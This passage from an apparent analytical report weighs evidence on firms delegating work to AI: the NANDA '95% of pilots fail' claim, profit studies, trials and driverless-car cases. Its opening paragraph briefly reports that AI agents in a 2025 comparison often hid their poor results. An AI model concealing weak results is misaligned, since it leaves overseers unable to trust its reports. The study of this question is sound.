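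Greater autonomy has helped firms most where the task was narrow, the firm could measure the result, and people added more inconsistency than knowledge. It has done worse than human judgment where people had information the system lacked, as the merchants did about new car parts. Agents also did worse than people in the 2025 comparison that included writing and design, and often hid their poor results. Even in the successful cases, people usually kept some control. Recruiters made every job offer, and developers decided which code to accept. At the car-parts retailer, people could no longer overrule individual decisions, but the company could still compare profits across its stores.

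An insurer might let an AI agent settle lost-luggage claims, where thousands of similar cases show what a reasonable payment is, and have a person decide disputed injury claims, where a call to the doctor could change the decision. A rival that used people for both would spend more on processing luggage claims and perhaps settle them less consistently. If it used the agent for both, it would save on staff but probably make expensive mistakes on injury claims.

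Apart from Hua's, these results come from systems of 2025 or earlier, so it is hard to tell how many more tasks a firm could safely delegate now. Newer models are clearly more capable. In the 2026 upgrades for which Hua had both scores, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old one on SWE-Bench Pro. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, which Hua cites, more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work. If that share has grown with the newer models, a firm that keeps people in charge of everything loses more than these experiments suggest.

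## What the reports of failed company pilots show

The third premise of the competition argument is that the gains from AI reach a firm's revenue or profit. The best-known evidence against it is the claim that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots fail. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and in a pilot a company runs a limited trial of a tool before deciding whether to use it widely.

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail spread from a Fortune story in August 2025, Estrada's *MIT report* (2025). Kahn (2025) says in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the claim contributed to a fall in technology shares within days. Zava (2026) writes in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* that the figure still comes up in budget meetings. Zava tried to reconstruct it from the original report and could not.

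### Where the 95% came from

The original report is *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They wrote it with Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and builds infrastructure for AI agents. The report presents "preliminary findings" from January to June 2025, drawn from:

- a review of more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public
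- interviews with representatives of 52 organizations
- a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences

Estrada instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other journalists repeated these numbers. The report gives 52 and 153 both at the front and in its appendix, so the larger numbers are wrong. Few readers could check this at the time. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, requested the report through a form on the project's website, received nothing, and eventually found it attached to a LinkedIn post. He described this in his own post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (Werbach, 2025).

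The report makes several different claims with the same number:

- 95% of organizations get "zero return" from generative AI.
- 5% of pilots that build AI into a company's systems are "extracting millions in value".
- 5% of custom AI tools reach production, meaning everyday use.
- 5% of organizations have successfully implemented an AI tool made for a specific task.

Challapally and colleagues give data only for the last claim. Their chart shows that 60% of organizations investigated such a tool, 20% piloted one and 5% implemented one successfully. They call the remainder a "95% failure rate".

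Even if the chart is right, it doesn't show that 95% of organizations got nothing. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one with a small benefit counted as a failure. The interviewers asked whether each organization had seen a measurable return, but the report omits how many answered yes. Werbach found this omission deeply suspicious and said the project should release its full data or retract the report. He added that the lack of proof that most AI projects fail doesn't mean that most succeed.

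### Three failure rates for the same firms

Suppose 100 firms follow the pattern in the chart. Sixty look at an AI tool made for a specific task, 20 pilot one and 5 put one to use. The failure rate is 95% if we count all 100 firms and 75% if we count only the 20 that ran a pilot. The chart also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eighty of the 100 firms look at one, 50 pilot one and 40 put one to use.

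| Firms counted | Failure rate, task-specific tools | Failure rate, general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 95% (95 of 100) | 60% (60 of 100) |
| Firms that looked at a tool | 92% (55 of 60) | 50% (40 of 80) |
| Firms that ran a pilot | 75% (15 of 20) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Only the bottom row describes failed pilots. The 95% includes 80 firms that never piloted a task-specific tool, 40 of which never looked at one.

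Wiblin (2026), a presenter for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, makes this correction and calls a 25% success rate "very impressive". But the 25% is hardly more reliable than the 5%. Challapally and colleagues say the chart reflects individual interviews. If they mean the interviews at 52 organizations, only about ten ran a pilot, and two or three of those succeeded. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

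The report's figures on buying and building AI make the success rate even less clear. About 67% of tools developed with an outside vendor reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools that firms built themselves. The overall deployment rate would therefore be at least 33%, which fits neither the 5% nor the 25% success rate unless deployment was a much easier test than success. A table in the same report labels almost identical figures as shares of all deployments, which would show how many deployed tools came from each group rather than how often each group's tools reached deployment. Neither reading matches Estrada's statement that internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased tools.

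The failure rate also depends on whether one counts firms or pilots. If each of the 20 firms ran ten pilots and five firms kept one tool each, 195 of the 200 pilots (97.5%) failed, but a quarter of the firms found something worth keeping.

### A strict test and a short window

The report's appendix gives a second definition of success: deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results. It says the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. But according to the report, firms with revenue above $100 million took at least nine months to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the best mid-sized companies took 90 days. Many large firms would therefore not have finished introducing the tool when the researchers measured its returns. The appendix says six months may be too short for complex systems.

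Wiblin points out that a project that broke even, or was on course to make money the following year, would count as a failure. But a tool could count as a success if somebody at the firm said it had a marked effect. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the report suggests.

The report does contain warnings that most headlines left out. It describes the chart as "directionally accurate", and says that organizations may define success differently and that those willing to talk may be unusual. Challapally also told Estrada that companies were often hesitant to share failure rates, so the interviews may have missed some failures. Werbach guessed that the authors had done their best without fully appreciating academic standards.

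Raynovich (2025) is much harsher in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. He says that 95% of companies can't be failing, because his research firm, Futuriom, has collected more than 130 case studies of businesses that report benefits from AI. He admits that the collection favors successes, and Futuriom sells access to its research. A 5% success rate among 2,600 firms would produce 130 successes, so the collection can't refute the 95% figure.

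The report supports only modest conclusions. In early 2025, many firms used general chatbots, far fewer had piloted a task-specific tool, and only a handful in a small sample reported a large effect from one. The report also suggests why the time workers save may not show up in a firm's financial results. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Workers often used these tools without the IT department's knowledge, and an employer can't put saved time to use if it doesn't know about it.

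The savings that Challapally and colleagues found came mainly from firms spending less on outside suppliers. They report savings of $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing, and a 30% cut in spending on outside creative work. Savings from a canceled contract appear in the accounts immediately and are easy to count, so the researchers may have missed gains that were more spread out.

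### A report that recommends more capable agents

The report behind the 95% figure recommends more advanced AI systems, although people often cite the figure as a reason to be cautious about AI. Challapally and colleagues blame most failures on a "learning gap", meaning that the tools don't remember feedback, need the same background information every time and don't fit the way a firm works. They recommend agents with lasting memory, such as ones that handle a customer's inquiry from start to finish or approve routine transactions. They also name NANDA's own technology as part of the infrastructure that such agents will need.

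According to Wiblin, all four authors develop or sell agent technology, and the report does not disclose this as a conflict of interest. The appendix does say that NANDA builds infrastructure for agents. Kahn thought that NANDA might have an incentive to portray current tools as failing, but saw no sign that this had skewed the results. The conflict matters most for the report's recommendation, which has little evidence to support it. When the researchers asked people to rate the barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about output quality came second. A system with a better memory might not fix either problem.

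Memory is also different from autonomy. An insurer's AI could remember every correction a clerk has made and still need approval for each claim, while another could pay claims without review but retain nothing from one day to the next. A firm could therefore close the learning gap without removing any checks.

The report did not compare firms that gave AI a lot of autonomy with firms that gave it little, so neither its failed pilots nor its successes can show whether more autonomy makes or loses money. Its closest evidence is a small table about purchasing departments. Narrow, simple tasks such as reviewing contracts were "fast wins", while attempts to have AI run the whole purchasing process failed. This fits the evidence from hiring and car parts that autonomy works best on narrow tasks, but the table omits how many firms tried either approach.

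### Other counts of abandoned projects

The data and research company S&P Global ran a larger survey at about the same time, of 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe (451 Research, *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, 2025). S&P Global found that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organization scrapped 46% of its projects between an early test and wide use. Kahn wrote that 42% of pilots had been abandoned, but that figure is the share of companies that abandoned most of their initiatives.

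The same survey found that the share of organizations using generative AI throughout the business had risen from 13% to 27%. Adoption and abandonment therefore grew together, as one would expect if firms were starting many projects and keeping some. Companies most often mentioned cost, data privacy and security as obstacles, according to CIO Dive. If an insurer cancels a project because it can't legally send medical records to a vendor, we learn little about whether the AI would have made money.

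Some of the most quoted numbers are forecasts. In July 2024, Gartner (2024), which sells technology research and advice, predicted that firms would abandon at least 30% of generative-AI projects after an early test by the end of 2025. In June 2025 it predicted that firms would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled* reports Gartner's argument that AI models were not mature enough to achieve complex business goals by themselves. Gartner was judging the models of mid-2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

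Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claim to sell AI agents actually do. If that is right, many of the canceled projects will have used ordinary software marketed as agents, and their failure won't be evidence about autonomy.

Two months later, Gartner (2025) warned executives at software companies that they had three to six months to set their strategy for AI agents or risk falling behind competitors. The two messages are compatible, since a firm can fall behind in a field where many projects fail. But a company that sells advice benefits when its clients fear both failed projects and falling behind. The NANDA report likewise warned that firms would soon commit to vendors and that there was little time to act. Such warnings can push a manager to delegate more to AI before any rival has gained from doing so.

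Newer figures are not much clearer. The consultancy Deloitte polled more than 3,000 executives for its 2026 report on AI in business, and The News International reported the result in *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). The executives answered for whole companies, so the poll is a rough guide to what happens to individual pilots. Deloitte also sells advice on getting pilots into production. The 25% matches the success rate of pilots in the NANDA chart, but the two studies asked different people about different things, so neither confirms the other.

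### Job cuts and returns

A Gartner survey published in May 2026 is more relevant to autonomy because every organization it covered was piloting or using AI agents, "intelligent automation" or other autonomous technology. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at organizations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. About 80% reported cutting staff. The rate was nearly the same among those reporting higher returns from the technology as among those reporting modest gains or losses.

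Gartner concluded that job cuts "do not create return". Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that Gartner's analyst Helen Poitevin said the companies with high returns were not the ones that had cut staff. That can't be right if about 80% of all the companies cut staff and the rate was nearly the same whether or not returns were high, because most of the companies with high returns must then have cut staff too. The survey gives no sign that cutting staff raised or lowered returns.

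The comparison is also imprecise. If half of the 350 organizations had high returns and half did not, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points between the groups, or hide a real one of that size. An organization that cut 1% of its staff counts the same as one that cut 30%. Gartner didn't say in its announcement whether executives included saved wages in the return. If they left out those savings, job cuts could have raised profits without raising the reported returns.

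Cutting jobs is also different from reducing oversight. An insurer could replace the clerks who draft letters and keep everyone who checks claims, or keep all its staff and tell them to stop checking. According to Fortune, the companies with the highest gains used AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright. This is evidence about how firms divide work between people and AI, but well-run companies may be better at both training staff and choosing technology. Gartner, which advises clients on skills, roles and new ways of operating, recommends investing in all three.

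Despite doubts about returns, Gartner forecasts that spending on AI agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Gartner (2026) also surveyed 321 customer service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 80% felt pressure to change their workforce because of AI, and that 31% had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by early 2027.

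### When failed pilots are worth paying for

A company can profit from pilots even if nearly all of them fail. Suppose an insurer runs 20 pilots at $100,000 each and 95% of them fail, leaving one that works. If that one saves $2 million a year, the low end of the outsourcing savings in the NANDA report, the insurer recovers the $2 million cost of all 20 pilots in a year. At a 5% success rate, running these pilots is profitable if a success is worth more than $2 million over its lifetime ($100,000 divided by 0.05).

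Some firms seem to be treating pilots this way. Verdantix, another company that sells advice, reports that firms are cutting weak AI projects and using the money to expand better ones. More than half of the firms it surveyed expected their AI budgets to grow by only 1% to 9% in 2026. CIO Dive reports that some companies have succeeded by concentrating on a few priority projects.

The search is cheap only if the firm can recognize a failure and limit the damage. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so a firm that relied on its employees' opinions could keep the wrong pilot. If the insurer let an agent pay real claims without review, the pilot could cost far more than $100,000. If reviewers checked every claim, the insurer would limit its losses and learn the agent's error rate.

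Rivals may benefit from the search too. If a second insurer finds out which of the 20 uses worked, it can run that one pilot for $100,000 and avoid spending the other $1.9 million. The first insurer would have to earn back the difference before the second catches up.

The reports of failed pilots weaken the third premise, because they suggest that in 2025 many AI projects never reached everyday use and that firms often struggled to find a benefit in their accounts. But the competition argument can hold even if most firms don't gain. If one insurer in 20 finds a use of AI that lets it cut its prices by a tenth, the other 19 have a cheaper rival, even though 95% of the industry has gained nothing. A failure rate doesn't show how much the winners gain or whether they check their AI less than the losers do. Measuring the gains takes evidence on whole firms, such as a survey of 6,000 executives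 and an experiment with startups.

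## What adopting firms gained in profit and growth

### What executives report

The broadest evidence on what firms have gained from AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, most often to generate text. But 89% of executives reported that over the previous three years AI had not affected their firm's productivity, which the survey defined as the volume of sales per employee. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

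The executives chose from five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. If 89% of firms gained nothing, the rest gained about 2.6% on average.

This method can't capture very large gains, because it counts a firm that doubled its sales per employee the same as one that raised them by 6%. If one firm in 100 had doubled them, the true average gain would be about 1.2%, four times the published figure. The survey is therefore good evidence that most executives had noticed no effect, but weak evidence about the most successful firms.

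The executives expected larger effects from AI over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7% on average. Executives in these survey panels have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead. That record doesn't show that they can tell how much of a change is due to AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

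Yotzov and colleagues asked which kinds of AI a firm used, not how intensively it used them or how much they did without approval.

### Profit margins and depth of use

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how deeply large American companies use AI. They had a language model score 510 companies from 1 to 5 for each year, using the passages about AI in the annual reports the companies filed with the US financial regulator from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, compared with 5% that scored either 4 or 5 in 2022. Technology firms made up two thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025, and no insurer scored 5.

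Yu and colleagues then compared each company's net profit margin (the share of revenue left as profit) across years in which its score differed. They also adjusted for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

| Score | What the annual report describes | Margin compared with score 1, non-technology firms | Margin compared with score 1, technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI | – | – |
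| 2 | Exploring AI or early steps | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | −2.7 points | +2.7 points |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | +2.4 points | +4.3 points |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and operations | +12.6 points | +5.0 points |

The column for non-technology firms shows a J-curve, in which performance falls after a firm adopts a technology and rises later. Only the changes at scores 3 and 5 in that column are clearly different from zero, and the fall is less certain than the rise. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the fall at score 3 was small enough to be due to chance, but the rise at score 5 remained, at 15 points for non-technology firms and 2.6 for technology firms.

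A gain of 12.6 points would be enormous for most firms, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Only 19 non-technology firms had reached score 5, and their margins were no higher than those of firms at score 1 in a simple comparison that ignored each firm's history. The estimate therefore depends on how profits changed at a handful of firms around the time their reports began to describe AI as central. Yu and colleagues treat all their results as correlations.

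The scores also depend on what companies choose to write in their reports. Apple scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it surely used some AI. American Water Works, a utility, went from 3 in 2021 to 1 in 2022, which may reflect a change in its report more than in the company.

Yu and colleagues found no gain in revenue per employee, which one might expect to rise if AI made these companies more productive. For non-technology firms at score 5, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from about −8% to +7%. At scores 2 and 3, revenue per employee was about 4% lower than at score 1. Firms at score 5 also had about 20% more staff than those at score 1, so their higher margins didn't come from getting the same sales out of fewer people. They may have cut other costs, raised prices, or had a few good years for reasons unrelated to AI.

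The score doesn't measure autonomy, since an insurer could score 5 by using AI at every stage of a claim, even if a clerk approved each result.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Companies also discuss AI in earnings calls, where managers present results and answer analysts' questions. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search 340,361 of these calls for statements that a company was actually deploying or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it made such statements two quarters in a row. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that were similar in size, growth and finances but had not adopted AI by this measure.

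| Yearly growth of adopters compared with similar companies | Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not clear) |
| Employees | −0.3 points (not clear) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (marginal) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier losses as the start of a J-curve and the later figures as the first signs of a gain. The later gain in revenue per employee may still be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to +3.3 points.

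The gain, if it is real, came with slower hiring and no clear increase in sales, so adopters seem to have lowered their costs without yet taking much business from similar companies. They could use the savings to cut prices later. But a company already planning to cut staff may also be keen to tell investors about AI, and matching companies on past results can't rule this out. The calls also don't show how closely anyone supervised the AI.

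Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found a similar change over time using a different measure, the number of employees with AI skills. Companies that invested more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to "organization capital", meaning lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which people build up by doing the work.

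This is more encouraging than Yu and colleagues' result for revenue per employee, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Babina (2026) warns in a review of this research, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, that data on inventing AI, using it, building it in-house and buying it can lead to different conclusions. For example, a company with many AI engineers may sell AI, while one that buys all its AI from a vendor may employ none.

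### The J-curve in American factories

When profit follows a J-curve, a study's result depends on when researchers measure it. Suppose an insurer earns $10 million a year, and adopting AI costs it $3 million a year for two years in software, training and disruption, then adds $2 million a year to its profit. A study of the second year would find that AI had cut annual profit by 30%, while a study of the fourth would find that AI had raised it by 20%. The insurer would not recover the $6 million until the end of the fifth year, and before then an otherwise identical rival that never adopted AI would have earned more in total.

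The most detailed evidence for this pattern within firms concerns older AI. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about the years 2017 and 2021. Both years were before ChatGPT, when a factory might use AI to find defects in pictures of its products. The surveys measured how much AI each factory used, not whether the AI acted without approval.

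Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on the AI index, a typical difference between factories, had on average 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all the labor, equipment and materials used). McElheran and colleagues also used a method designed to separate cause from correlation, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%.

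The much larger figure comes from an instrumental variable, which affects whether a factory adopts AI but is assumed to have no other effect on its productivity. McElheran and colleagues used one related to whether a lack of AI skills had held the factory back. This method can measure the effect only on factories that adopted AI only because they didn't face that obstacle, not on those that would have adopted it anyway, perhaps because they already had good data and an obvious use for AI.

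Imagine that 40 factories adopt AI and 10 of them are marginal in this sense. If those 10 lose 44% of their productivity and the other 30 gain 12%, the average loss is only 2%. The 44% estimate is therefore not the average effect of AI on American factories. It does suggest that a firm could lose a lot by following a bold rival into a technology it isn't ready for.

McElheran and colleagues found signs that the early losses were real, not just a result of accounts that record training as a cost and ignore its later value. Factories that adopted AI had more unfinished goods waiting between steps, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories did worst. About half of their productivity loss was associated with dropping "lean" management practices that had worked well before, which make problems visible and let workers deal with exceptions as they arise. These practices resemble checking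 an AI system's output because both help people notice errors. The finding is therefore limited evidence that adopters can lose money by giving up ways of noticing errors.

Results were better in the later part of the curve. From 2017 to 2021, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity at younger factories. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%.

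These gains apply only to businesses that survived, so they could overstate the benefits of adoption. If 10 factories with equal output adopt AI, one closes and the other nine grow by 5%, a study of the survivors will show 5% growth even though the group's total output fell by 5.5%. Studying only the factories that used AI could also miss benefits to other factories in the same firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate that in firms with several factories, those without AI had 40% higher labor productivity if the firm used AI elsewhere.

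### Trials in online retail

Trials inside a single company can show more clearly what caused a gain. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analyzed seven randomized trials that a large international online retailer ran from September 2023 to June 2024. The trials involved millions of customers and products, and prices stayed the same in both groups.

| What AI did | What the other group got | Result |
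|---|---|---|
| Answered customers' questions before they bought | An automatic message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, if there were any | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Contested chargebacks (payments that customers dispute) | A few outsourced workers, mostly using templates | 15% higher success rate |
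| Translated live chats for human agents | The same agents without translation | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The bottom of the range, no detectable effect on sales, comes from the two remaining trials, which were in advertising. Most of the gains came from more people buying something, not from larger orders. Customers didn't return more products or leave worse ratings, so there is no sign that the AI pushed them into purchases they regretted.

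The largest gain, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that dealt with customers by itself, but the retailer had been offering these customers no help. The trial therefore doesn't prove that autonomy produced the gain, since a human agent, or a chatbot whose answers someone checked, might have sold as much or more. The retailer hadn't staffed this service because it needed its people for problems after a sale. This points to a real advantage of autonomous AI: it can do work that isn't worth a person's time, where there is no human check to remove.

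The chargeback trial comes closer to comparing AI with people, but the outsourced workers had time to handle only a small share of cases carefully, and sellers got the first chance to respond in both groups. In the live chats, AI only translated, and people kept control of the conversation.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together raised customer spending by about $5 per customer a year, before the cost of the goods and the AI. Managers had chosen the uses they thought most promising, so a typical use would probably gain less. One of the study's authors worked for the retailer and two others were consultants to it. Fang and colleagues also note that the gains may shrink if competitors adopt the same tools, an effect the trials couldn't measure because they compared customers within one company.

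### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the largest gain in any of these studies, from a trial with 515 startups. The trial tested whether firms fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where to use it. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business skills.

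The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for staff didn't change.

Because both groups had AI, the trial measured the effect of learning how other firms had reorganized, not the effect of having AI. That makes it good evidence that reorganization is a condition for large gains, though the case studies may also have taught founders useful things about business that had little to do with AI. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, particularly for young firms over a short period. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program, which is impressive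 but still makes it a very small company.

That startup used AI for a chain of tasks, from classifying documents and checking compliance to pricing bids, without hiring technical staff. Another replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules. These firms evidently delegated a lot, but they are two examples out of hundreds. The published results don't compare startups that reviewed the AI's work closely with ones that didn't.

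Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI from the start with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees, with a larger share of engineers and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. Investors valued the two groups about equally, which implies about 33% more value per employee at the AI-native firms (1/0.75). The smaller share of managers doesn't necessarily mean less oversight of AI, since managers mostly supervise people and the engineers could be checking the AI carefully.

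A valuation also reflects investors' guesses about future profit, and investors can get too excited about AI. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose more than 600% after it announced it would rename itself NewBird AI.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 94,789 American startups founded before ChatGPT and estimates what share of each one's tasks generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, startups with more exposed tasks cut staff and were more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, both in total and per employee. The estimated staff cut was 8% for a startup with every task exposed, which would be about 2.5% at the average exposure of 31%. But exposure is based only on the work a firm did before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show which firms later used AI heavily or whether they let it act alone.

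### How a small average can hide large gains

Most executives see no effect from AI, while one trial found nearly double the revenue. The difference is partly because a few big winners can produce a large average. Kim, Kim and Koning found that the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. In a hypothetical group of 100 startups without the case studies, 90 earn $5,000 each and 10 earn $55,000 each, for an average of $10,000. If the case studies raise the revenue of the top 10 to $145,000 each and do nothing for the other 90, the average rises to $19,000, which is 1.9 times as much.

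Gains and losses can also cancel out across firms. In an earlier trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. The average effect was zero, according to Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* Entrepreneurs who had been doing well raised their revenue by more than 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. The AI only gave advice, so the difference came from what people asked it and what they did with the answers.

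None of these studies shows whether the firms that gained the most checked their AI less than others did. They may just have found better uses for it.

Bottlenecks explain why even a large gain in one kind of work can add little to a firm's results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted three kinds of AI tools, and matched each with a similar developer who had been working a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But with all three, projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

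This is one of the few studies here that separates tools by autonomy, and it found that the more autonomous ones increased output. But most of that extra output was held up at later steps that people still did, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which measures how well more AI output can make up for a shortage of human work. The elasticity is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other.

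If AI-written code (*C*) and human work on later steps (*H*) matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for output:

output = ((*C*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

| Code | Human work on later steps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

If a firm produces 180% more code with the same human work, its output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. If the firm also doubles how much gets through the later steps, output more than doubles. This creates the pressure to drop review that Pistillo and colleagues derived from Amdahl's law, though a firm could also hire more reviewers or give them better tools.

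Speeding up review would help only if people wanted more of what the firm makes. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any marketplace. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may take time to find new ones. In either case, a developer who dropped review to release apps faster would have had more apps to sell, probably with more faults, but no more users.

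Firms can remove a bottleneck by reorganizing work, without giving up human review. Suppose an insurer uses AI to write letters asking customers for missing documents, but each letter waits three days for a clerk's approval. Writing the letters faster saves almost no time. The insurer could send them without review, but it could also have the AI check for missing documents while customers fill in their claims, which would make most of the letters unnecessary. Finding changes like this takes time and knowledge of the business, which helps explain why gains arrive late and why some firms gain much more than others from the same AI.

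## Bold firms against cautious rivals

The fourth premise is that a bold firm takes business from cautious rivals before its errors start to hurt it. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to be bold or cautious, so the evidence comes from the histories of particular firms.

### How to read a case

An account of a failed AI project is evidence about competition only if it includes a rival's results. If an insurer's claims agent fails, cautious insurers benefit only if they keep customers or money that the bold insurer loses.

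A comparison between a bold firm and a cautious rival also has to specify what the bold firm did differently, since it may have delegated more to AI, checked less, or expanded faster. It has to set a measure of success and a time period too, because a firm can gain customers while losing money, and can lead its industry one year and collapse the next. The two firms will also differ in other ways, such as how much money their owners can afford to lose.

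Publicity distorts the sample. Suppose 100 firms let AI handle customer complaints alone, and it goes badly at 10 of them. If journalists report 8 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes, 47% of the reported cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 10%. Well-known companies add to the distortion because their embarrassments get more coverage than a mid-sized firm's savings on paperwork. Company announcements favor successes, especially when the company sells AI.

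### Four attempts at driverless cars

Self-driving cars provide the best cases, because several firms tried to do the same job, sometimes in the same city under the same regulator.

**Uber** tested its self-driving cars with a person behind the wheel. On March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

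**Cruise**, owned by General Motors (GM), removed the driver and expanded quickly. In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

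**Tesla** opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from inside each car, and began removing these employees in 2026. Its Cybercab, designed for the service, started carrying passengers in September 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the first two months.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then added cities one at a time. It first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

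| Firm | Person in the car | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | One safety driver, earlier two | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | None | Closed its robotaxi service |
| Tesla | An employee at first, later none in some cars | About 1,000 cars |
| Waymo | None | About 4,000 cars |

Waymo, the usual example of a cautious firm that won, delegated all of the driving to AI. It was cautious in that it tested its cars for a long time and opened new areas slowly. Uber was the only one of the four firms that never carried a passenger without a person at the wheel.

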